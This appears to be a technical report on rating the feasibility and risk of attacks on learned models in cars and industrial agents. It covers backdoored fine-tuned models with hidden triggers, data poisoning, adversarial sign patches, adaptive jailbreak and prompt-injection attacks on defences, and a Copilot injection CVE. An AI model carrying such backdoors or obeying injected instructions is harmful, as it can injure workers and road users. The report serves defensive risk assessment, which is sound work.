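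In the second case, the supplier of the plant's maintenance agent downloads a fine-tuned model from an unknown publisher and tests only whether it handles normal tickets. The attacker has trained the model to restart the conveyor whenever a ticket contains a certain part number.

| Step | Sign reader | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the source | Job at the picture supplier: difficult access (10), carmaker's specification (3) | Free account on a model-sharing site: moderate access (4) |
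| Insert the change | Proficient (3), one week (1) | Proficient (3), one week (1) |
| Get past filtering and testing | Expert (6), three weeks (4) | No extra effort |
| Trigger the effect | Sticker on a public sign: moderate access (4) | Public ticket form: unlimited access (0) |
| **Complete path** | **time 4, expertise 6, knowledge 3, access 10: total 23, low** | **time 1, expertise 3, knowledge 0, access 4: total 8, high** |

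Adding every number in the sign reader's column would count the attacker's skill, time and access more than once, giving a total of 31 and a very low rating. Without the second person's check, the attacker would need only proficient skill and a week, and the total would be 17, or medium feasibility. The check therefore lowers the feasibility rating by one level.

The expert's three weeks are an assumption, and the available evidence is limited. Schröder and Breier used the same type of attack but poisoned half the training set, far more than one employee could alter unnoticed.

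If the poisoned sign reader goes on sale, anyone who learns about the sticker can skip the first three steps. They only need to put the sticker on a sign, which scores 4 points for access and has a high feasibility rating. A team that discovers that a released model was poisoned should therefore rate only the trigger.

### What lowers feasibility

Breier and colleagues ask developers whether their data came from trustworthy sources, whether they checked its integrity, whether authorised people labelled it and whether they protect the trained model from changes. A "yes" should change the rating only if the measure makes one of the four steps harder.

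Provenance records list each item's source, its hash and when the team obtained it. They stop the expired-domain attack, since a replaced picture no longer matches its hash, but they don't help if the page already contained poison when the team recorded it. Graf and colleagues suggest also using provenance for filtering, such as by removing comments or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch nearly everything, because so little poison is needed and their poison reads like ordinary text.

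If the agent's supplier accepts only signed files from one known publisher, the first step is harder because the attacker has to get into the publisher's systems. Access becomes difficult, and the total rises from 8 to 14, or medium feasibility. Forging the signature would also require a strictly confidential key, for a total of 25, but an attacker who alters the model before the publisher signs it doesn't need the key, so the rating stays at medium. Checking the signature also doesn't show whether the publisher trained on poisoned data.

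Curating data makes poisoning harder if the team controls who can contribute and checks the contributions, as the carmaker does. If the carmaker collected pictures with its own test cars, the picture supplier could no longer poison the data, but the carmaker's own employees still could.

Retraining deserves points only if the team has tested it, because in the studies, training on clean data removed some backdoors and left others almost intact. To test it, the team can plant a harmless backdoor, run its normal training and check whether the trigger still works. Retraining from scratch is more reliable, but the team also needs provenance records to know which data is clean.

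Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, because the agent has to issue the harmful command whatever the trigger is. The conveyor's hard-wired guard works similarly. If the attacker also has to tamper with the guard, the total rises from 8 to 17, and feasibility is medium even though the supplier never found out its model was poisoned.

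## Turning robustness test results into a rating

A manufacturer who wants evidence for a feasibility rating can commission a robustness test, in which testers attack the model and record how often it gives wrong answers. They usually report accuracy under attack, the size of the change to the input, the number of queries and the success rate. The rating is based on the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires, and the usual results include none of these. Meyers also found that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how well models withstand real attacks.

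### What each measure can inform

Robust accuracy is the share of the whole test set that the model classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate has more than one definition. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) counts only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. Cinà and colleagues divide by the whole test set, so images the model misreads even without an attack also count as successes. Suppose a model reads 940 of 1,000 signs correctly without an attack and 470 with one. Its robust accuracy is 47 percent, and the attack success rate is 50 percent by the first definition and 53 percent by the second.

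Both figures depend heavily on how large a change the testers allow. A curve of robust accuracy across many sizes of change is therefore more useful than a single figure. Even the curve may be of little use for rating an attack on a sign, because the usual limit restricts how far each pixel can change, while a printed patch can completely replace the pixels it covers.

| Test result | Factor it can inform | What it leaves open |
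|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy or success rate | Elapsed time and window of opportunity, through the number of tries | The skill behind each try |
| Size of the change | Window of opportunity, because a conspicuous object may not stay up for long | The time it takes to find the change |
| Number of queries | Elapsed time, if the testers also give the seconds per query | Whether the attacker can query a bought unit or only the victim's |
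| Computing time and hardware | Equipment, and a lower limit for elapsed time | All the human work |
| What the testers knew about the model | Knowledge of the target, if they fail without that information | Whether another attack could do without it |
| The testers' hours and backgrounds | Elapsed time and expertise | Whether somebody else would be faster |

The hours the testers spent are the most useful of these results and the easiest to forget. A manufacturer should ask for timesheets when it orders the test, because nobody can reconstruct the hours afterwards.

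### Repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 2 percent of the time succeeds at least once in 100 tries with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87. The attacker needs 35 tries for an even chance and 149 for a 95 percent chance. At ten seconds per try, 149 tries take about 25 minutes, so a 2 percent success rate doesn't raise the elapsed time rating if the attacker can try freely.

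Tries are often not independent. An average success rate of 2 percent could mean that attacks succeed on one sign in ten, with a 20 percent chance per try, and never on the others. An attacker who makes 100 tries on one randomly chosen sign then succeeds with probability 0.10, not the 0.87 calculated by assuming independence. In the tests on four commercial cars, each attack worked every time or never, and published attempt curves for language models also show that some scenarios are much weaker than others. The formula can also underestimate the attacker's chance of success, because a query-only attacker learns from each answer and so has a better chance on later tries. Testers should therefore report successes for each sign or patch separately, along with the order of the tries.

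Sometimes a failed try ends the attack, for instance because a guard steps in. If every failure does so, the attacker's chance is simply p, or 2 percent. If a failure ends the attack with probability c, the chance of eventual success is:

p / (p + c − pc)

With p at 2 percent, this gives 17 percent if one failure in ten ends the attack, and 67 percent if one in a hundred does. The obstacle belongs under window of opportunity, much as the draft ISO/IEC biometric standard counts limits on the number of tries under access to the product. But it protects only the victim's unit, not a copy the attacker owns.

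### How a weak test inflates effort

A robustness test can fail to find adversarial examples because the model is resistant or because the testers used a weak attack. Robust accuracy is high in both cases. If the attack was weak, an analyst who treats the result as evidence of resistance will give points for effort that an attacker does not need.

One known cause is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that an attack follows but leaves the weakness in place. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes how researchers responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of complementary attacks, against which many models that had seemed reliable did much worse. The same attack can also be far weaker in one free library than in another, so Cinà and colleagues recommend checking an implementation before relying on it. Their benchmark keeps the best altered image that an attack finds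 within its query budget, while many libraries return the last one.

Average scores can also understate how well the strongest attack works. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences against patches that hide people from a detector. On the detector CenterNet, the defences PAD and NutNet had similar average scores for finding people, 69.0 and 71.0. Against the most effective patch, PAD scored 41.0 and NutNet 62.7. An attacker can choose that patch, so the analyst should base the rating on the worst result.

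A test with few tries can also miss an attack that sometimes works. If an attack has a 2 percent success rate, testers who make ten independent tries have an 82 percent chance of seeing no successes. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, zero successes in ten tries is compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent. Ruling out a rate above 2 percent at the same confidence level takes about 150 failures in a row.

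### Attacks adapted to a defence

Tests that use only standard attacks measure how well the product resists attackers who don't know about its defence. Assuming attackers lack this knowledge is optimistic if anyone can buy a unit and study it.

The largest differences are in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power and tested whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. An analyst can therefore use their results to withdraw points given for a defence, but not to rate elapsed time.

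Defences for image classifiers lost less. AAA-sine distorts the scores that a model returns so that a query-only attacker's progress looks like a setback. In *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), an attacker who alternated between following the scores and doing the opposite reduced the model's accuracy from 61.7 to 41.5 percent. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests its own defence, which uses a built-in probe to detect altered images. Robust accuracy fell from 39.6 to 27.2 percent when the attack also tried to avoid triggering the probe. When the researchers gave that second aim ten times as much weight, robust accuracy rose to 34.7 percent, because the attack then put too little weight on fooling the classifier. A badly adapted attack can make a defence look better than it is, so testers who report "adaptive attacks" should also explain how they tuned them.

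*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that operate a browser. With a defence called SnapGuard, attacks lured one agent to the attacker's page 26.7 percent of the time before the attacks were adapted and 90.0 percent after. The agent went on to interact with that page 10.6 percent of the time before adaptation and 84.4 percent after. The other defences already performed badly, and adaptation made little difference to them. DeAction, which performed best on the same agent, let 70.4 percent of attacks succeed before adaptation and 74.1 percent after.

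The effect of adapting the attack ranges from about 4 percentage points to more than 80, so an analyst can't correct an unadapted result by subtracting a standard amount, and somebody has to run the adapted attack.

### Three proposed conversions

Schröder and Breier found no way to express the attacker's effort as a single value because steps, seconds and gigabytes have no common unit. Their 17-minute attack on a sign classifier produced four results that the reader has to interpret separately: the time, the number of steps, the hardware load (9 percent of the processor and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory) and a damage score of 4.62. Even the steps are not comparable with one another, since choosing a backdoor and training a substitute model each count as one step.

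Schröder and Breier say they calculate the damage score by separately subtracting accuracy and three similar measures from 1 and adding the results. The figures in their table give a sum of 3.89, and no such sum can exceed 4, so the score of 4.62 must come from some other calculation.

Their finding also applies to the ISO/SAE 21434 table, whose points are a common unit only by convention. An expert's skill scores six times as many points as a week's work, but no experiment supports that ratio.

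FRAME, the method by Shapira and colleagues, does produce a single number. The system's owners answer a questionnaire about one threat actor, with each answer scaled from 0 to 1. For each attack, FRAME multiplies the relevant answers, takes the logarithm and rescales it, so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1. It takes success rates from a database of published attacks and gives the closest matches the most weight. The rest of the calculation is:

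likelihood (digital or physical) = feasibility × success rate

overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

risk = 10 × overall likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10

Suppose a digital attack has a feasibility of 0.6 and a success rate of 0.5, and its physical version has a feasibility of 0.4 and a success rate of 0.25. The likelihoods are 0.30 and 0.10, which combine to 0.37. With an impact of 0.8, the risk is 2.96.

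The impact formula in the paper seems to contain a mistake. It subtracts each severity score from 1 and multiplies the results, so a single harm with a severity of 0.9 gets an impact of only 0.1. According to the text, impact should rise with severity, and it would if the formula subtracted this product from 1.

Shapira and colleagues validated FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations: a scorer of customer reviews, a malware classifier for email, a controller for mobile network traffic, an image quality ranker, a satellite beam controller and a product relevance classifier. The system owners said whether they agreed with the top five attacks, and three experts jointly gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. This is encouraging, but the experts saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it. Having them rank the attacks first would have been a stricter test. The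 experts also wanted a question about query volume, because monitoring may detect an attack that needs many queries.

For a safety assessment, FRAME's treatment of success rates is the larger concern. It multiplies by the success rate only once, so an attack that works 2 percent of the time gets a fiftieth of the likelihood of one that always works, even if the attacker can try 100 times. In the paper's example of a defence, training the review scorer to resist attacks cuts their success rate to 30 percent, so FRAME multiplies the old risk of 5.984 by 0.3 to get 1.795. But the old risk already included a success rate, which the new one should have replaced. Because feasibility is relative to the other attacks on the list, the score is better for deciding which attack to examine first than for comparing two products.

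The draft biometric standard rates the effort an attack took instead of converting its success rate. The evaluator counts a weakness as found when an attack succeeds once and as exploited when it succeeds again, then rates the effort using the draft's own point table. The product fails if any such attack rates at or below the level of the evaluation. An attack that works twice in 500 tries therefore counts as much as one that always works, unless a limit on tries makes access harder.

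This is the best of the three models for a TARA because it starts from a working attack and bases the rating on what someone needed to carry it out. Its weakness is that a laboratory has nothing to rate if it finds no working attack.

### No credit without evidence

Breier and Hou have a rule for that case, written for hardware attacks. Until the required evidence exists, the analyst gives no credit for resistance and uses low reference values. One of their examples is an attack that extracts keys from a security chip by measuring its power use. The attack scores 27 points (very low feasibility) with a summary of the supplier's evaluation, but only 8 (high feasibility) without it. If the impact is severe, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 when the summary is missing.

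Breier and Hou don't accept a description of a countermeasure as evidence, because it doesn't show how well the countermeasure works. If the harm is major or severe and the attack yields something that works beyond one unit, such as a key that all cars share, they ask for tests on hardware and software representative of production, with results that the team can review. For lesser risks, they accept a summary of an evaluation that covers the configuration in use.

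The reasoning suits learned models well. Many cars share one sign-reading model, so by analogy that model needs the stronger kind of evidence. The results on adaptation suggest also requiring testers to design their attacks around the product's defences. Until such a test exists, a printed patch keeps the 8 points given to an attack on an undefended model.

The rule penalizes a manufacturer whose model is resistant, because the feasibility rating stays high until somebody pays for the test. That seems justified where a misread sign could kill someone, and it gives the manufacturer a reason to order the test.

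### From a test report to five factor levels

Suppose a sign-reading camera has a filter that removes suspected patches. A laboratory buys a camera and tries to make it read 30 as 80 while a car drives past the sign. (The details are illustrative.)

The testers first print 60 patches from published attacks, and none works. An engineer with general machine learning skills then spends two weeks on the problem with public toolkits and a current AI system, and also fails. Finally, a specialist in patch attacks redesigns the attack to get around the filter and makes 50 new patches. One of them works and fools the camera on 18 of 20 further drives.

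| Finding | Factor and level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy is 94 percent if no pixel changes by more than 8 steps out of 255 | None, because a printed patch has no such limit | – |
| The specialist needed 18 days, including 40,000 queries to the camera at ten seconds each | Elapsed time: up to 1 month | 4 |
| The specialist succeeded where the engineer had failed | Expertise: expert | 6 |
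| The testers used published papers and a camera that anyone can buy | Knowledge of the target: public | 0 |
| The patch has to stay on a public sign, but any passing car will do | Window of opportunity: moderate | 4 |
| The testers used a PC with a consumer graphics card, a screen and a colour printer | Equipment: standard | 0 |
| **Total** | **Medium feasibility** | **14** |

The 1 in 50 success rate is the share of patches that work, not the chance of success per drive. The attacker can find the working patch at home, and the 18 days already include the time spent on the other 49. The relevant figure on the road is 18 out of 20.

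If the laboratory had stopped after the 60 published patches, it would have reported a success rate of zero. An analyst might then have entered more than six months of work by an expert, giving a total of 29 and a rating of very low feasibility. Under the no-credit rule, the total would have stayed at 8 and the rating at high. Although the longer test found a working attack, it gave the camera a lower feasibility rating than the rule would have allowed without that test.

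The 14 points are for the person who creates the patch. A layman who copies it scores only 4 points, for access to the sign, so feasibility is high. Breier and Hou rate hardware attacks by the copier's score, unless the attacker has to redo the difficult work for every unit. A team that keeps the medium rating should record its assumption that nobody has published a pattern that works on this camera.

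## Scoring machine learning vulnerabilities with CVSS and its AI extensions

When a team buys a camera or a maintenance agent, one of the product's weaknesses may already have a published score, usually a CVSS score from 0 to 10 in a security advisory or public database. CVSS scores and feasibility ratings measure different things, so the team can't substitute one for the other, even though doing so would save a lot of work.

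### What a CVSS score is for

A CVSS score helps an organisation decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification of the current version, defines scores of 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or more as critical. The base score combines ease of attack with harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, so an easy attack that does little damage can have the same score as a difficult one that does a lot, even though their feasibility is very different.

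CVSS also defines ease more narrowly than a feasibility rating does. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly and has advanced knowledge of the target. The attack complexity metric excludes the time and number of attempts an attack takes, and no metric covers the attacker's skill or tools. CVSS therefore covers only part of one of the five attack-potential factors, window of opportunity.

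Suppliers normally publish only the base score. The customer is supposed to add threat metrics, which reflect whether working exploits exist, and environmental metrics, which reflect how the customer uses the product. Few base scores account for a camera's role in a car, because the people who assigned them didn't know about the car.

### What version 4.0 adds

Version 4.0, released in November 2023, divides the old attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers only obstacles that somebody built for security. The new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that exist for other reasons, such as a moment the attacker has to catch. A printed patch on a road sign shows how this compares with the ISO/SAE 21434 factors:

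| Obstacle | CVSS 4.0 | ISO/SAE 21434 |
|---|---|---|
| The camera has a filter that removes suspected patches | Attack complexity: high | Expertise and elapsed time |
| The patch works only in low evening sun | Attack requirements: present | Window of opportunity |
| The attacker needs a month of experiments | No metric | Elapsed time |
| The attacker needs confidential design data | No metric, because CVSS assumes this knowledge | Knowledge of the target |

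The attack requirements metric is useful for learned models because many attacks on them work only some of the time. But it has just two values, none and present, so it can't distinguish an attack that works on 2 percent of tries from one that works on 90 percent. It also doesn't lower the score further when attack complexity is already high, because FIRST's scoring procedure puts a vulnerability with either obstacle, or both, in the less severe of two groups. For example, if the patch already works only in evening sun, adding the filter doesn't lower the score.

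CVSS 4.0 keeps the same four attack vectors, so attacks that use light or sound still don't fit any of them. It also replaces the old formula with a lookup table. A team that uses the exploitability formula in ISO/SAE 21434 therefore still needs the metrics and weights from version 3.1.

The safety metrics are the other important addition. A supplier can mark a vulnerability's safety consequences as present or negligible, but this doesn't affect the score. The customer can set the impact on other systems to "safety", which can raise the score. In both cases, the threshold is a major injury to at least one person, as defined in the functional safety standard IEC 61508. One broken leg and a crash that kills ten people get the same value, so the metrics can't replace the impact rating in a TARA. The customer can still use the supplier's rating as a warning that the supplier expects injuries.

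### A flaw in a method or in a product

Before scoring a vulnerability, someone has to decide what it is. In March 2020, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, published a very broad vulnerability note covering all neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual training method. According to the note, an attacker who can interact with such a classifier can always find adversarial examples for it.

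The note's examples include speech recognition, face recognition and a 2019 demonstration in which stickers on a closed course made a Tesla change lanes. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended training models on adversarial examples, along with ordinary layers of defence. It named no vendors because the note didn't describe a particular product.

A flaw this general is impossible to score. According to the note, an attack could take anywhere from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time, which could mean 0 or 4 points for elapsed time. The harm ranges from a badly transcribed sentence to a crash. CERT/CC left all the CVSS metrics blank, and the page shows a base score of 0. A program that imports scores automatically would therefore rank the best-known weakness of learned models below every software bug that scores above 0.

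The CVE list, a public catalogue that gives each vulnerability a number, uses a narrower definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) quotes it as a problem in a component that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The paper argues that learned models fit this definition badly, partly because a flaw in a model has to be statistically valid. A single misread sign doesn't show much, since every model misreads some. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should normally go to the frameworks and applications that load a model rather than to the model itself. This position suits NVIDIA, which develops models, but the harm does depend on the application.

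A TARA mostly avoids the dispute because each attack path ends in one product. The CERT/CC note gives a reason to include attacks on the sign reader, and the rating then comes from testing it. But because each product is assessed separately, twenty carmakers that buy the same model may file twenty separate findings. Each team should record which model and version it tested so that others can recognise a shared weakness.

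### Fifty-six attacks and four scoring systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan, whose study found little variation between scores for attacks on language models, chose eight attacks of each of seven types. The types were white-box and black-box jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion, extraction of data or models, inference about training data, and poisoning. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI scored every attack under four systems:

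| System | Method | Results for the 56 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| DREAD | Average of five scores out of 10, such as damage and reproducibility | 5.6 to 8.0 |
| CVSS | Eight metrics for ease and harm | 5.3 to 9.3 |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Fifteen factors for the attacker, the weakness and the harm | 1.9 to 4.9 |
| SSVC | A decision tree that recommends how soon to act | "Immediate" for 47, "Scheduled" for 8, "Defer" for 1 |

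SSVC saturates most clearly, with 84 percent of the attacks in its most urgent category. The CVSS results vary more than the study's conclusion suggests. Four of the printed scores don't match the metrics listed for them. For example, one attack is scored 7.1, while three others with the same metrics are scored 7.5. Recalculated with the version 3.1 formula, the 56 scores range from 3.7 to 9.3, with 1 low, 23 medium, 30 high and 2 critical.

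The individual metrics hardly vary. The attack vector is "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, so it hardly helps to rank them. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also measured variation within each type of attack, but eight similar jailbreaks should get similar scores. Low variation is a fault only if the attacks differ in difficulty or harm, which the study did not measure independently.

For a TARA, the more relevant test is to put the study's four exploitability metrics into the ISO/SAE formula. This rates 24 attacks high, 24 medium, 7 low and 1 very low. The spread seems reasonable, but the order is questionable because four of the eight prompt injections, including indirect injection, rate low. The scorers assumed that these attacks were highly complex and needed some help from a user. But an attacker who hides an instruction in a fault ticket doesn't need much skill or an unusual mistake by the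 technician.

The study's main weakness is that language models did the scoring. Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested the models on nine older vulnerabilities that already had published scores. The models reproduced all the CVSS metrics for seven of the nine, but all the SSVC values for only one. Even the CVSS result may overstate the models' accuracy, since the published scores could have been in their training data.

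The human reviewers also influenced the results. GPT-4o at first gave two attacks identical scores under the OWASP Risk Rating, then changed some after a reviewer asked for distinct evaluations. Such a request creates variation whether or not the attacks differ. In another case, a reviewer asked whether attacks that manipulate gradients affect integrity, and the model changed its answer, probably correctly. If a panel of people scored the same attacks, their scores would show how much of the pattern comes from the scoring systems rather than the scorers.

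### One prompt injection with several scores

In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in its assistant M365 Copilot. An outsider could inject commands that made the assistant disclose information over a network. The database record from GCVE (2025) contains Microsoft's score and one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), both under version 3.1:

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
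| Attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction | network, low, none, none | network, low, none, none |
| Harm reaches beyond the vulnerable component | yes | no |
| Harm to confidentiality | high | high |
| Harm to integrity | low | none |
| **Base score** | **9.3: critical** | **7.5: high** |

The scorers agree on how easy the attack is and differ only on the harm. Both sets of metrics give 3.89 under the ISO/SAE formula, so feasibility is high. A team that copied the base scores would wrongly let the disagreement about harm affect its feasibility rating.

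Two later command-injection flaws in Copilot also score 9.3, according to STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025). STAR Labs also gives the first flaw a score of 8.1, adjusted because a fix exists and nobody has shown a working exploit. Microsoft chose the same metrics for CVE-2025-32711, so that flaw has a third possible score of 8.1.

Some databases add a forecast of the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. CVE-2025-59252 and CVE-2025-32711 have identical CVSS scores, but the forecast was 0.5 percent for the first on STAR Labs' page and 7.2 percent for the second in November 2026. These forecasts help a company decide what to patch this week. They shouldn't change a feasibility rating, because that rating excludes motive.

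### OWASP's score for AI agents

For AIVSS, its scoring system for AI agents, OWASP requires a CVSS 4.0 base score as the starting point and explicitly rules out version 3.1 scores, so neither score for CVE-2025-32711 would qualify. An assessor gives each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1 and calculates:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

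The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection. The default threat multiplier is 0.97, and the default mitigation factor is 1.

These formulas come from version 0.8, released on 19 March according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) reported that version 1.0 would follow in 2026. Version 1.0 does not seem to be out yet, but a team should check for it before using the formulas.

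In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant. The agent shuts down a city's water supply and starts a decontamination. This table gives OWASP's scores, and the last column is one reasonable way to sort the factors:

| Factor | A score of 1 means that the agent | Water plant | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | acts in critical systems without human approval | 1 | both ease and harm |
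| Tools | controls broad, powerful tools | 1 | harm |
| Language | acts directly on plain-language instructions | 0.5 | ease |
| Context | decides on the basis of many outside signals | 1 | ease |
| Non-determinism | behaves variably, with weak safeguards | 0.5 | ease |
| Opacity | leaves no trace of why it acted | 1 | harm |
| Persistence | keeps memories between sessions | 0.5 | both |
| Identity | can take on other roles and permissions | 0 | harm |
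| Multi-agent | works with many other agents or systems | 1 | harm |
| Self-modification | can change its own tools or code | 1 | both |
| **Sum** | | **7.5** | |

The base score is 6.9, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 2.26. The total is 9.16, or 9.2 after rounding, which raises the weakness's severity from medium to critical.

AIVSS makes saturation worse because its uplift fills part of the gap between the base score and 10, which pushes all scores closer together at the top. The base scores of OWASP's ten examples range from 2.1 to 9.4, and three are critical. After the uplift, they range from 7.1 to 10.0, and seven are critical. OWASP sensibly advises against treating a 9.4 and a 9.7 as different, but that leaves little to distinguish the seven critical examples.

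The examples also show how much the score depends on the assumed consequences. Two involve injected instructions. The base score is 9.4 for an agent that can run code on internal systems, but 2.1 for an online assistant that gradually starts to give inaccurate answers. The assessors judged the second attack to be more complex, but they also assumed it would do far less harm. The examples therefore don't provide a typical score for prompt injection.

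### Does autonomy make an attack easier or worse?

An agent's autonomy can make an attack easier and increase the harm it causes. At the bottling plant, letting the agent restart the conveyor without approval made the attack 4 points easier but did not change the severity of the worker's injury. With an agent that trades shares, autonomy could also increase the harm, because the agent could lose much more money before anyone intervened.

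AIVSS gives autonomy the same weight in every case. If the water plant required human approval for a shutdown, the sum of factors would fall to 6.5 and the score from 9.2 to 8.9. As with the conveyor, how much approval actually helps depends on whether the person checks anything besides the agent's summary. Unlike a single autonomy score, an attack path can show this difference.

Counting harm twice is a bigger problem for a TARA. The water plant's base score already includes high harm to integrity and availability. Of the agent's 7.5 points, 3 come from factors that mainly affect harm and 2.5 from factors that affect both harm and feasibility. If the team combines the AIVSS score with an impact rating, it counts the harm from the same flooded filter or closed valve again.

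The effect can be large. The example's metrics for ease are adjacent access, low complexity, high privileges and no user interaction. With the weights of version 3.1, the ISO/SAE formula gives:

E = 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.90

This means very low feasibility. If the team read the critical AIVSS score as high feasibility, the risk value for a severe impact would be 5 instead of 2. Much of that increase would come from what the agent can do after the attack, which doesn't make it easier to get malware onto the laptop.

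The very low rating may not be right either. Suppose the attack takes a proficient attacker (3) up to a month (4), using a contractor's documents (3), moderate access (4) and standard equipment (0). The total is 14, which is medium feasibility. These values are assumptions, but the analyst can test each of them, which is much harder with a score that mixes ease and harm.

The ten factors in OWASP's list are more useful as a checklist. The analyst can use autonomy to judge whether the attack path needs a step for deceiving a person, and persistence to judge whether one planted instruction keeps working for weeks. Tools, identity and connections to other agents belong in the damage scenario, where they may raise the impact rating. Recording each effect in only one place avoids counting it twice.

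OWASP's advice on treatment is also good. When the uplift exceeds the base score, as with the assistant whose score rises from 2.1 to 7.1, OWASP recommends restricting the agent rather than focusing on the technical flaw. However, the formula may undervalue such restrictions, because even strong protection reduces a score by only a third. The water plant would still score 6.1 if a hard-wired interlock made the dangerous action impossible. OWASP calls the one-third limit provisional. Rating the complete attack path is more accurate for a guard that physically stops the harm.

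### Expert rankings and decision trees

Scoring systems can also use expert judgement without adding up weights. To develop CVSS 4.0, FIRST divided some 15 million combinations of metrics into 270 groups, asked experts to compare examples from each, and used the comparisons to produce the lookup table. This avoids the false precision of multiplying arbitrary weights, and experts usually find it easier to say which of two vulnerabilities is worse than to score either. But the ranking can only use differences that the metrics record. Two attacks on a camera look identical to the experts if they differ only in the skill or number of tries they need.

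SSVC uses a decision tree instead of a score. Analysts answer a few questions, such as whether attackers already exploit a flaw and whether they can automate the attack, and the answers lead to an action. The GCVE record for CVE-2025-32711 includes answers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA: no known exploitation, automation possible, and total technical impact. Readers can see what the decision depends on and which answer would change it.

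OWASP is developing SSVC trees for AI agents, to be used alongside AIVSS. They will need finer questions than the general version, which recommended immediate action for 47 of the 56 attacks. Asking whether an attack still works when a person has to approve each action would separate many of those 47. Such a tree could help a manufacturer decide how quickly to respond to a newly reported flaw. It would not replace the five factors, because an analyst can't infer how much work an attack took from how urgent the response is.

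## Combining feasibility with severity of harm

A patch that makes a car misread a speed limit does little damage if the car only shows the wrong symbol on its dashboard, but it can kill someone if the car speeds up. The risk value therefore depends on both feasibility and impact. ISO/SAE 21434 lets each organisation choose how to calculate it, and an annex gives a matrix and a formula as examples.

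### The example matrix and formula

Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, reproduce the matrix. The second column here adds the matching severity classes from ISO 26262:

| Impact rating | ISO 26262 severity class | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | S3: death, or injuries that the victim may not survive | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
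| Major | S2: severe injuries that the victim will probably survive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | S1: light or moderate injuries | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | S0: no injuries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) gives a frontal collision as an example of severe impact, class S3. A car driving past a school at 80 km/h belongs in the same class. The printed patch therefore gets a risk value of 2 if the analyst rates its feasibility as very low because the attack is physical, and 5 if the analyst adds up attack-potential points and gets a high feasibility rating.

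The formula is:

R = 1 + I × F

Both scales run from 0 for negligible impact or very low feasibility to 2 for severe impact or high feasibility, with 1 and 1.5 in between. A severe, highly feasible attack therefore gets 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. After rounding down, the formula agrees with the matrix except for a severe attack with very low feasibility, where the matrix gives 2 and the formula gives 1, the same as for an attack with negligible impact. In a railway example in Unger and colleagues' paper, the lowest feasibility likewise makes the risk low even for a disaster. The matrix seems the better choice for learned models, because a "very low" rating may only mean that nobody has tried the right attack yet.

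Because the most feasible path sets the threat scenario's rating, a defence against only one path may not lower the risk. If a new filter in the camera made the patch's feasibility very low, the risk value would stay at 5 because an attacker could still paste an ordinary printed 80 over the 30. Checking the sign against a stored map would make both paths harder.

### Rules from other methods and industries

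Other methods can give a higher risk for the same feasibility and impact ratings. Abouelnaga and Jakobs apply HEAVENS to a faked speed limit message with high feasibility and major impact, and get a risk of 5, where the ISO/SAE matrix gives 4. An attack through roadside units, with low feasibility and major impact, gets 3 instead of 2. A supplier and a carmaker that exchange risk values therefore also need to share the matrix they used.

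The EVITA project's method adds a third input for safety risks, controllability, which describes how well the driver can still prevent an accident. Henniger, Apvrille and colleagues define four classes in *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks*. In class 1, a normal human response can usually avoid the accident, and in class 4 no human response makes any difference.

In the paper's example, an attacker makes a car brake by faking an emergency ahead. The attacker has to forward a brake message from elsewhere (8 points) and fake the car's satellite position (11 points). Because the attack needs both steps, the harder one sets the probability of success, which is class 4 out of 5. Safety severity is class 2, for severe injuries, and controllability is also class 2, which results in a safety risk of 4.

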